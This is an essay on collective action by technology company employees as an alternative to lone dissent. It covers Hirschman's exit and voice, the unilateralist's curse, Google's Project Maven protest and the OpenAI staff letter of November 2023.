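# Collective action by technology company employees as an alternative to lone dissent

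## Lone dissent, the unilateralist objection and what employees can do together

Employees of technology companies sometimes come to believe that their employer is building or selling something dangerous. In lone dissent, one employee acts against the employer's course on their own judgment, by leaking documents, resigning in public or refusing the work. In employee collective action, several employees coordinate letters, walkouts, strikes, pledges or threats to resign together, to change what their employer or a government does. Staff at Google, OpenAI and other companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have tried both since 2018. The choice between them is partly tactical and partly theoretical, because according to a well-known argument in philosophy, well-meaning people who each act on their own judgment will, taken together, act too often.

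A hypothetical engineer at an AI company has seen test results that she thinks show a planned release is dangerous. Her manager disagrees. Nineteen colleagues have seen the same results, and none has objected in public. She can resign, complain to the board, give the results to a journalist or refuse to work on the release. She can also ask the nineteen colleagues what they think.

### Leaving and objecting

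The usual terms for her options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which dealt with customers, members and citizens who face an organisation in decline. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. An engineer who resigns quietly uses exit, and if she also publishes her reasons, she uses both. A leak is voice aimed at outsiders, while refusing one task and keeping the job amounts to a partial exit.

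Leaving has a moral appeal. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short summary of Hirschman's book, notes that people who leave a group are no longer complicit in what it does, and that their departure can signal that something is wrong. Voice is often harder and more stressful, but a resignation on its own gives an employer very little information. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a paper that revisited the book, contrasted the rich detail that voice supplies with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". He thought voice mattered most where the producer did not yet know how to make the product well and needed to learn what was going wrong. His example was day care for small children. A company training AI systems that it only partly understands seems to fit at least as well.

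Exit can even fail to show that anyone is unhappy. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who keep switching between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. The same could happen if researchers move between rival AI companies over safety worries, with each company losing some worried staff and hiring others.

Hirschman attributes part of people's reluctance to speak up to free-riding. If a protest changes a policy, everyone who wanted the change benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person has a reason to stay quiet and let somebody else take the risk. People who seem apathetic may care considerably but expect someone else to act. Hirschman also thought this calculation can reverse when the public interest is at stake, because some people come to experience taking part as a benefit in itself. He predicted that customers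 would leave if a food's taste declined but complain if it became a health hazard. On that account, a dangerous product should lead people to speak up. The silence of the nineteen colleagues is still hard to interpret, because they may think the release is fine or may be waiting for someone else to go first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose the engineer decides to leak the test results. Even if she is honest, careful and unselfish, there is an argument against leaking that depends on how many other people could have done the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each of several well-meaning agents can take a step alone, the step happens more often than is best, because only one of them has to misjudge it for it to happen.

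One of their hypothetical examples concerns scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Nobody in the story acts from greed or spite. The secret gets out because the most optimistic member can reveal it without the others' agreement.

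The model behind the example assumes that there are N agents, any one of whom can take the step regardless of what the others want. All of them want to take the step if and only if it serves the common good. The value of the step, V*, is the same whoever takes it. No agent knows V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and not biased towards optimism or pessimism.

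Now let the step be harmful, so that V* is below zero. An agent will wrongly judge it to be good whenever her error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Write p for the probability of that mistake. An agent avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all N agents avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of the twenty people at the engineer's company has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful leak to be good, the chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of them leaks is therefore about 64%. With the same individual error rate, it would be 23% for five people and more than 99% for a hundred.

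Bostrom and colleagues ran the same calculation with errors drawn from a normal distribution. If the step's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, a single agent mistakenly takes the step about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

The 64% is the chance that a harmful leak will happen, not the chance that a leak which has happened was harmful. If the leak were a good idea, a group this reliable would almost certainly include someone willing to make it, which is the right outcome. The curse causes damage when a step is somewhat harmful, because a modest error is then enough to make it look worthwhile.

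A similar problem arises in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Bidders who each estimate the value of an oil field may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. Adding bidders makes the problem worse, even though the average of their estimates becomes more accurate. Bostrom and colleagues stress that whether a unilateral step happens likewise depends on the highest estimate in the group rather than the average.

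The unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking a project. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, any one person can block it, and the more people who have this veto, the more likely it is that someone will use it when they shouldn't. Refusing to work can be such a veto if the employer has nobody else who could do the job.

Among the real cases in the paper, Joseph Rotblat's comes closest to an employee's dilemma. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish nuclear physicist, realised that uranium fission could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, triggered the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the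 German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether his disclosure was a mistake. Still, a conscientious man disclosed a secret because of an estimate he later thought too high, which is the kind of error the model describes.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. It applies when several people are acting for the common good and any one of them could take or spoil the step. Each should become less willing to do so alone, by just enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often. The principle still allows people to act alone sometimes, and there are several ways to follow it.

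The most natural remedy is to talk. If the agents share their data and reasoning, the disagreement may go away. The engineer could do this with her nineteen colleagues, though she might not know who they all are, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts. Talking is also awkward when the dispute is over whether to share the information. She cannot show the results to an outside expert to find out whether leaking them would be wise, since that would already be a leak.

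An agent who cannot consult anyone can still correct her own estimate. In an auction, a sensible bidder asks what the object is probably worth given that hers is the highest bid, and bids less. The engineer would similarly ask how good the leak is likely to be, given that she is the only one of twenty people who favours it. In the paper's worked case, where the true value and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, an agent who shares the choice with one other should act only if her estimate is above 0.54. With four agents in all, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this. People are bad at such calculations, and the value of a leak can seldom be expressed as a single number.

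The remaining route lets people keep their opinions but asks them not to act on them alone. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule that replaces many separate decisions with one would do. Even letting the tallest person decide performs well in the paper's model, because the group then has one chance to make the mistake instead of many. More serious candidates are deference to existing laws and customs, and a majority vote among those able to take the step. A vote follows the median opinion, so one person with an extreme estimate cannot swing it. If nobody can hold a vote, each person can try to predict how one would go and act only if she expects a majority in favour.

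American microbiologists set a precedent for doing this as a profession in mid-1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) until they could settle its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing the work. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also recommended building institutions that would make unilateralist situations rarer.

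Essays such as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* dispute the principle, and the paper that proposed it concedes that the history of whistleblowing is hard to reconcile with it.

### The objection to lone dissent, and why acting together looks like an answer

Applied to the workplace, the argument leads to the unilateralist objection, which holds that a lone dissenter should not act when equally informed and well-meaning colleagues hold back. On this view, the engineer should treat her colleagues' restraint as evidence. Suppose that each of the twenty also has only a 5% chance of the opposite mistake, judging a good leak to be harmful. The chance that exactly one of the twenty will favour the leak is then about 38% if it is harmful and practically zero if it is good. In this model, finding herself alone should make her almost certain that the leak is harmful, however sure she felt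 beforehand that it was good.

That result depends heavily on the premise that the nineteen held back because they judged the leak to be harmful. If they held back because they feared losing their jobs, or because each expected someone braver to go first, their silence may be hardly any evidence against leaking. Hirschman's account of free-riding gives a general reason to expect this sort of silence in any large workplace. The objection is therefore strongest when the engineer knows what her colleagues think, and much weaker when she knows only that they have done nothing.

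The unilateralist objection also applies to some kinds of lone dissent more than others. A leak fits the model closely because anyone with access can do it, one leak is enough, and nobody can take it back. A quiet resignation hardly fits. The person resigning does not decide for the other nineteen, and the effect depends on who is leaving, whereas the model assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. A public resignation is somewhere in between, and is closer to a leak if the person reveals things the company had kept secret.

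Joint action looks like a remedy because many people must agree first. If the engineer drafts a letter and promises not to publish it until ten of the twenty have signed, she can no longer act on her alarm alone. The number of people who must agree before a joint action goes ahead is its quorum. Schubert (2022) lists three ways for a group to avoid the curse: a shared decision procedure, deliberation before acting, and a norm of deferring to what the other members believe or do. A letter with a quorum can roughly provide all three, since people argue over the draft, the signature count works a little like a vote, and the organisers agree to drop the plan if too few people sign. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the quorum and on whether the signers decided independently.

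A quorum can also stop a good step. The larger the quorum, the closer the group comes to the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where a few mistaken or timid people can block something worthwhile.

### Forms of joint action and the source of leverage

The main forms of joint action differ in how much the participants put at risk. A letter or petition is the least risky. It takes a few minutes to sign, but managers may later use the list of names against the signers. In a walkout, employees leave their work together for a few hours or a day, which is more visible and may cost them some pay. A strike lasts longer, often until the employer concedes something or the strikers give up, and the strikers go without wages. Employees who jointly threaten to resign risk their jobs and any shares in the company that they have not yet earned.

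This order is only rough. People who sign a threat to resign lose little if the employer gives way at once, but may lose a great deal if it refuses. The risk also varies by person. A famous researcher with three outside offers may risk less by threatening to quit than a colleague on an employer-sponsored visa risks by signing a polite letter. In Hirschman's terms, a letter is pure voice, while a joint threat to resign uses the prospect of exit to make voice harder to ignore.

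Some arrangements can support any of these forms. A union is a standing organisation through which employees bargain with their employer, so they do not have to organise afresh for each dispute. A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of others make it too, so people need not fear being the only one to walk out. In US labour law, concerted activity means employees acting together over their working conditions, which the law protects within limits.

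All of these depend on leverage, meaning how much employees can hurt an employer by withdrawing their work or public support. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist argues that technical staff at AI companies have far more leverage than other technology workers because their skills are scarce and in demand. An ordinary software company can choose from thousands of people for most roles, but very few people can extend what the most advanced AI models do. Such people take years to train, and standout researchers were receiving pay packages of $5 million or more a year. On this view, losing them could be fatal to the company.

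The commentary is an investor's opinion, and some of its evidence is weak. Its estimate that perhaps a hundred people in the world know how to build a state-of-the-art model comes from a single unnamed technologist, and the investor adds that the number has since grown. The reasoning is sound enough, but it ties the researchers' leverage to their scarcity, so anything that made them easier to replace, including the automation of their own work, would reduce that leverage. Only a small group has it, and a letter signed by a thousand people from other parts of the company would not necessarily carry the same weight.

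Brookings also describes limits on what one person can do. Perhaps no employee can stop the release of a model alone. Executives control the training budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and employees who resign are replaced. But building a model takes many people, so a few committed staff can influence the work. If this is right, employees have a practical reason to act together, separate from the unilateralist's curse, because losing a whole team may halt a project while losing one researcher is an inconvenience.

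### Imitation and pressure

Employees who act together face problems that a lone dissenter does not. Herding is joining because others have joined, rather than on one's own assessment. In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them. For example, the fortieth person to see a letter may reason that thirty-nine colleagues are unlikely to all be wrong. Employees may also feel pressure to sign because leaving their name off could bring a penalty, from unfriendly colleagues to a damaged career. Preference falsification occurs when social or material pressure leads people to publicly state views they do not hold. The social scientist Timur Kuran, who wrote a 1995 book on the subject, mentioned only social pressures in the definition that The Hindu quotes, but fear of losing pay or a job can have the same effect.

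Each of these undermines the independent judgment that the case for a quorum depends on, and the pressure can come from more than one side. Koker's *Choice under Pressure* models people caught between two opposing pressure groups, who can leave, say sincerely what they think, or misrepresent it. When leaving and speaking sincerely would both hurt them too much, their best option is to misrepresent their view. An employee whose managers want silence and whose teammates want signatures may be in that position, and then neither her signature nor its absence reliably shows what she thinks of the release.

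## Google employees against Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google worked on it under an 18-month contract, which it decided not to renew after thousands of employees objected. Organisers still cite the protest as proof that technology workers can change what their employer does, though the events were more complicated.

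### What Google was building

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work started Maven in April 2017, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software that would pick out vehicles and other objects. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) first reported Google's part in the project on 6 March 2018. The article said Maven's software would recognise up to 38 categories of object and could also track individuals as they came and went. The military had reportedly been using it against the Islamic State since December.

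A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying TensorFlow APIs, interfaces to its free machine-learning software, for recognising objects in unclassified images. Gizmodo later pointed out that if this was all Google supplied, the Pentagon could have carried on without its help.

The internal documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describe closer involvement. A Google team visited an air force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Engineers kept improving it with the military. They started with detecting and classifying objects and some tracking, and were considering harder uses that the customer wanted.

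The emails also contradict what staff heard about the money. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told them that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In September 2017 Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had told colleagues that it would bring in $15 million over 18 months and that the programme's budget would grow to $250 million a year. She linked the contract to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, apparently meaning the JEDI contract, worth $10 billion over ten years. Google did the Maven work through another contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

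### From an internal post to a public letter

According to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), several senior engineers raised objections with management before most of their colleagues had heard of Maven. News of the project spread in late February 2018, after an employee wrote about it on Google's internal social network without permission. Google was an easy place to organise because its founders had encouraged staff to question authority, it had tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards, and any employee could question the executives at a weekly meeting.

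At one of these meetings in March, an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology. She asked how she could tell management that Project Maven was not okay. Google co-founder Sergey Brin answered that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. In Hirschman's terms, Brin was offering her voice, but he did not promise that it would change anything.

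Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI, and Gizmodo reports that some sessions included speakers who opposed Maven. The organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven every week. They also handed out stickers, made mocking memes and kept a count of the people who quit.

They also wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Someone leaked the letter to The New York Times, and it became public on 4 April with about 3,100 signatures. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and Kowitt gives a final total of nearly 5,000.

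About a dozen employees resigned in protest by mid-May. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number at "dozens", but Gizmodo is the better source for it because it spoke to several of them. Some objected to any military work, while others were angrier that executives had become secretive and had stopped listening. One realised they could no longer recommend Google to anyone and wondered why they were still there. Many of those who resigned explained their decisions in a document that circulated inside the company, so Google could learn more from their resignations than Hirschman thought an employer could learn from silent exits.

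Academics outside Google joined the protest in the same month. Their open letter had more than 90 signatories when it appeared, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, which names Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, among its authors. By 25 June the letter had 1,179 signatures, according to *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, the page where ICRAC, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, hosted it. The academics wanted Google to end the contract, stay out of military technology and autonomous weapons, and never let the military use the personal data it had collected. The signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, who had been Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate adviser.

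The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May. On the morning of 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later the company published its AI Principles.

People acting alone made much of the Maven protest possible. One employee wrote the unsanctioned post, and others talked to Gizmodo, leaked the letter or passed on the emails. Any one person with access could have taken these steps, and there is no sign that a quorum approved any of them. Thousands of people could sign the letter only because somebody had already disclosed a project that Google was keeping quiet. The protest is therefore poor evidence that joint action can replace lone dissent.

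Leaks also hurt colleagues who had no say in them. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer and longtime activist at Google, told Kowitt that she opposed leaking product information because it gave management a strong reason to tell employees less. When someone leaked a staff meeting to a reporter in real time that August, one employee stood up and swore at the unknown leaker, and his colleagues applauded.

### The demands and the AI Principles

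The employees demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and that it "draft, publicize and enforce" a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology." Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints both demands in full.

Google did not meet the first demand as written. It let the contract run to its end, which The Intercept (2018) placed in March 2019. *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI* (2018) put it at the end of 2019, but 18 months from September 2017 is March 2019. Work therefore continued for about nine months after the announcement. Still, the employees got most of what they wanted on this demand, since Google gave up any follow-up contract.

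They got less from the second demand. Google did draft a policy and publish it. In its principles, Google ruled out four kinds of AI application:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

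The same document committed Google to more work with governments and the military, in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. It contained no promise about contractors. A ban on "warfare technology", the employees' phrase, would plausibly cover software that helps an air force choose where to look, but a ban on weapons might not. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles. The review teams that Google later set up were internal and answered to the company.

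The principles may not have excluded Maven. Google could argue that the software's main purpose was to sort images and that its surveillance broke no accepted norm. The academics, who thought drone strikes were legally doubtful, would have disagreed. The principles left that judgment to Google, and in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

The principles may have had some effect in the meantime. In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, the company said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked the necessary security clearances. The missing clearances might have been enough on their own, so this is weak evidence that the principles restrained Google.

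### How much the signatures show

The signers were a small part of the workforce. Kowitt reported in May 2019 that Google and its parent company Alphabet together had more than 100,000 employees, and 4,000 signers would be about 4% of that. The company had been growing, so the share in spring 2018 was probably somewhat higher. If the workforce was 80,000 at the time, it was 5%. The final total of nearly 5,000 signers would be about 5% of 100,000 employees, or a little over 6% of 80,000.

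Google told Kowitt that its activist employees were a small but vocal group whose opinions did not represent the staff at large. That may be true, but the signature count can't establish it, because the 95% who didn't sign include people who supported Maven, people who never saw the letter and people who agreed with it but kept quiet. In Google's staff survey for 2018, 74% of respondents had confidence in Pichai and his team, down 18 percentage points from the year before. Maven explains only part of the drop, because by then staff had also learned of a censored search engine for China and a $90 million payout to an executive accused of sexual misconduct.

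Google defended the project by saying that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". In April a spokesperson added that it was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. Sources familiar with the programme later told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms neither selected targets nor ordered strikes. But they did help analysts narrow their focus to potential targets. Google's description of what the software did by itself was accurate, but people could use the results to plan an attack.

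Google also claimed that most of the signatures predated its explanation of the project. If so, thousands of signers may have been reacting to a rumour in the same alarming post, rather than assessing the project independently. A former employee gave this some support, telling the Center for Public Integrity that people "immediately heard drones", thought of automatic target recognition, and quickly moved on to targeted killing.

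The letter quoted Google's main assurance, Greene's statements that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and "will not be used to launch weapons", and replied that the military could easily use it for those tasks once it had the technology. Anyone who read the letter before signing had therefore seen both Google's defence and an answer to it. Executives had also addressed Maven at a staff meeting by the time the letter became public, yet nearly 1,900 of the eventual signatures came after its publication.

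The claim could still be literally true, because 3,100 is more than half of 5,000. But it matters only for people whose objection rested on a factual mistake, such as believing that Google was building a weapon. The letter opened with the view that Google "should not be in the business of war", and someone who signed for that reason would have had no reason to change their mind after learning that the software only labelled trucks. It is also hard to sympathise with Google's complaint that employees were uninformed, because it had kept the project from them and its explanation included a figure of $9 million that its own sales team's emails contradicted.

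### Why Google gave way

The best evidence of Google's motives is a remark by Greene at the 1 June meeting. Three people told Gizmodo she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced the report. The evidence is second-hand, but it is specific and all three people gave the same account. However, "backlash" could mean angry staff, hostile headlines or both.

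Pichai played down the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference later that year, and added that he had listened to the people who worked on AI. A chief executive has a reason to say this, since admitting that a petition worked would invite more. Even so, his account fits the argument in the Brookings commentary that a few scarce specialists hold the leverage. If AI researchers told him privately that they disliked Maven, their opinion may have counted for more than several thousand signatures from the rest of the company.

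Executives were afraid of the press. In September 2017, months before most employees knew about Maven, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues by email that the contract was "red meat to the media". She worried about a story that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Her emails became public the day before Greene's announcement, but the timing may be a coincidence, because a company would normally need more than a day to abandon a line of business.

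The resignations cannot have hurt Google's workforce much, because a dozen people among tens of thousands are easy to replace. Some may have been harder to replace, such as Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who quit over Maven and said that her work would have enabled the project's later stages. The resignations probably mattered more as news, since Gizmodo described them as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

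Google may also have been worried about recruitment, though there is less evidence for this motive. The employees who signed the protest letter warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", and computer scientists whose students Google might want to hire signed the academics' letter. But the damage to recruitment was the protesters' prediction, and neither Greene nor Pichai mentioned hiring in their reported remarks.

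The contract's low value made it easy to give up, although Google stood to lose more than $15 million if its sales team really expected $250 million a year and an advantage in the competition for JEDI. Google may also have been reluctant to do defence work from the start. According to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*, it had earlier pulled a robotics company it owned out of a Pentagon competition and cut some of the defence contracts of Skybox, a satellite start-up it had bought. If so, the employees were pushing Google back towards its earlier reluctance.

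Supporters immediately credited the employees. Common Dreams' *Following Worker Revolt, Google to End Drone Technology Contract with Pentagon* quoted a comment congratulating them on having "forced the company's hand". The later campaign group No Tech for Apartheid describes the limits on weapons and surveillance in Google's AI principles as specific concessions to the Maven protest. Both claims are inferences from the order of events. Google told reporters in early March, before the letter was public, that it was drafting policies on military uses of machine learning, though employees had started to object by then.

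The protest very probably changed the outcome, because the backlash would have been much smaller without it. But signatures, resignations and press coverage reinforced one another, and nobody can say what any one of them would have achieved alone. Google was also giving up a small contract in a business it had only begun to enter, so the case gives little reason to expect the same result when employees oppose work that a company depends on.

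### Maven without Google

The Pentagon kept the programme going. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's share, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, emailed staff that another technology company would take over the work, but did not name it. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that the contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved this. Later that month The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril Industries, a defence start-up. By July, The Intercept (2019) was reporting that a start-up with money from Gradient Ventures, a Google-backed fund, was helping the army analyse battlefield drone data. Google employees told the site that such investments seemed to get round the company's commitments.

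The protest failed if its aim was to stop the military from using AI on drone footage, but it did unsettle the Pentagon. An internal memo of 28 June warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative" and risked alienating the experts it needed. The department asked an advisory board of technology experts to propose ethical principles for military AI, and the board's director sought critics to take part. It is unclear whether this led to more restraint. Officials were also trying to improve the image of military AI, and the department's new AI centre named disaster relief as one of its first projects.

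Defence officials resented Google's decision, and some called the company unpatriotic. General Joe Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had a hard time with companies that worked to enter the Chinese market and then refused to work for the US military. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, argued that if people refused to work on Maven, the military would still use AI but would hire less capable people, whose mistakes might put soldiers in danger. These complaints raise a question of authority, because the Pentagon answers to elected politicians and it is not obvious that about 5% of one company's staff should override its choices because of their own politics.

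The organisers replied that they were deciding what to do with their own work. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and took part in the protest, told Kowitt that people were starting to refuse to be complicit, and that she saw few other structures "checking tech power". The academics added that Google had moved into military work without any public debate. Management's appeal to "our" military also meant little to many employees in other countries.

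The Pentagon lost one supplier and had others waiting, so the charge that employees dictated defence policy is overstated. Google had no veto in the sense used in discussions of the unilateralist's curse. The complaint is stronger within the company, because the employees wanted a rule that Google would never build warfare technology, which would also have bound colleagues who were glad to do that work. Only Google's executives could adopt such a rule, however, and the version they adopted still allowed many military contracts.

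## The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On 20 November 2023, about 97% of employees at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed three days earlier. By comparison, about 5% of Google's staff signed the letter against Maven. Altman returned to his job within the week. The letter shows how much leverage the staff of an AI company can have. But the directors they defeated had the job of restraining the company, which makes the letter an uncomfortable example for anyone who hopes that joint action will make such companies more careful.

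### The dismissal

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the for-profit company that sold its products. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on the board with three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

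The board said that Altman had not been candid with it and gave almost no details. Most of what the public now knows about its reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. According to Fortune (2026), the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Toner testified that the board had no single cause for dismissing Altman, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

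These witnesses spoke under oath, but several have interests of their own. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to them losing their board seats. Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Sutskever owns OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion.

Early press reports emphasized safety more. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported that the dismissal followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, accused Altman's allies of spreading a false account that played on hostility towards people who worry about advanced AI. Zvi shares those worries, but the later testimony does point mainly to honesty and oversight. Few employees can have known about the memo when they decided whether to sign.

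### Three days to 747 signatures

Sutskever took questions from the staff at a hastily called meeting after the dismissal. At least two people asked him whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to the transcript that Victor and colleagues obtained. He had misjudged the staff's mood. He later admitted that he "had not expected them to cheer" but had not expected strong feelings either way, Calcalist reports.

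The executives soon turned against the board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal journalist who wrote a book about Altman, Murati and other executives threatened that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors did neither, and negotiations over Altman's return lasted through the weekend. On Sunday night the board rejected him again and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive.

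Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. The staff letter refers to the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary they would join, so its final text must have been written after this offer, which became public at about midnight San Francisco time. At 8:39 that morning, *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported more than 500 signatures. Unless the organisers had collected names on an earlier draft, about two-thirds of the company signed overnight.

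The count kept rising through Monday and had passed 700 out of 770 by mid-afternoon in San Francisco, according to Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725. The final number usually given, 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, comes from *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times and based on unnamed people with direct knowledge. The New York Times published a list of 702 names, which would still be 91% of the staff.

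It is less clear who wrote the letter. Shontell, who edited Fortune, wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft it. She named neither the firm nor her source, so the claim warrants caution. If it is true, the letter was partly the work of people who stood to lose their investment. The letter also includes a complaint about what the directors had told "the leadership team", which suggests that somebody close to the executives helped write it.

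The letter made three demands, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces:

- All the current directors must resign.
- The board must appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd".
- It must reinstate Altman and Brockman.

The threat attached to these demands was less definite than most headlines implied. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, then said more firmly that they would take this step "imminently" unless the board gave in. They set no date for leaving and had no contractual obligation to leave. The letter also stated no minimum number of signers, so an early signer could not make her signature depend on how many others signed.

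The signatories included Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. By signing, Sutskever called for every director to resign, including himself. He also posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company, according to Reuters' *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*. He did not say he would leave the board.

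### Anger, trust and the fear of collapse

The letter was mostly about the board's conduct. According to Brian Fung's report for CNN, the employees complained that the directors had mishandled the dismissal, had not given enough evidence for it and had negotiated in bad faith with the company's leaders. They also said the directors had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity could in principle reach that conclusion about a company it controlled, but it was alarming for employees to hear when nobody would tell them what Altman had done.

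There is good evidence that the complaint about the board's conduct was fair. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour, and he called the board's handling of the episode "amateur city". He had a large investment to protect, but Sutskever, who had voted with the majority, also faulted the other directors for rushing, lacking experience and taking poor legal advice, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

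The staff could not have known why the board stayed silent. Hagey reports that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence against Altman and that the directors felt unable to reveal this. They had counted on her to calm the employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she pressed them for a fuller explanation and joined the revolt. Many employees were therefore angry about a decision that nobody had explained, and Murati, who was best placed to explain part of it, had signed the letter with them.

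Anger at the process does not fully explain the demands. Employees who did not know why the board had dismissed Altman could not be sure the dismissal was wrong. They could have asked for the evidence, or for an outside investigation, before calling for his return. However, the executives had already demanded an explanation and failed to get one.

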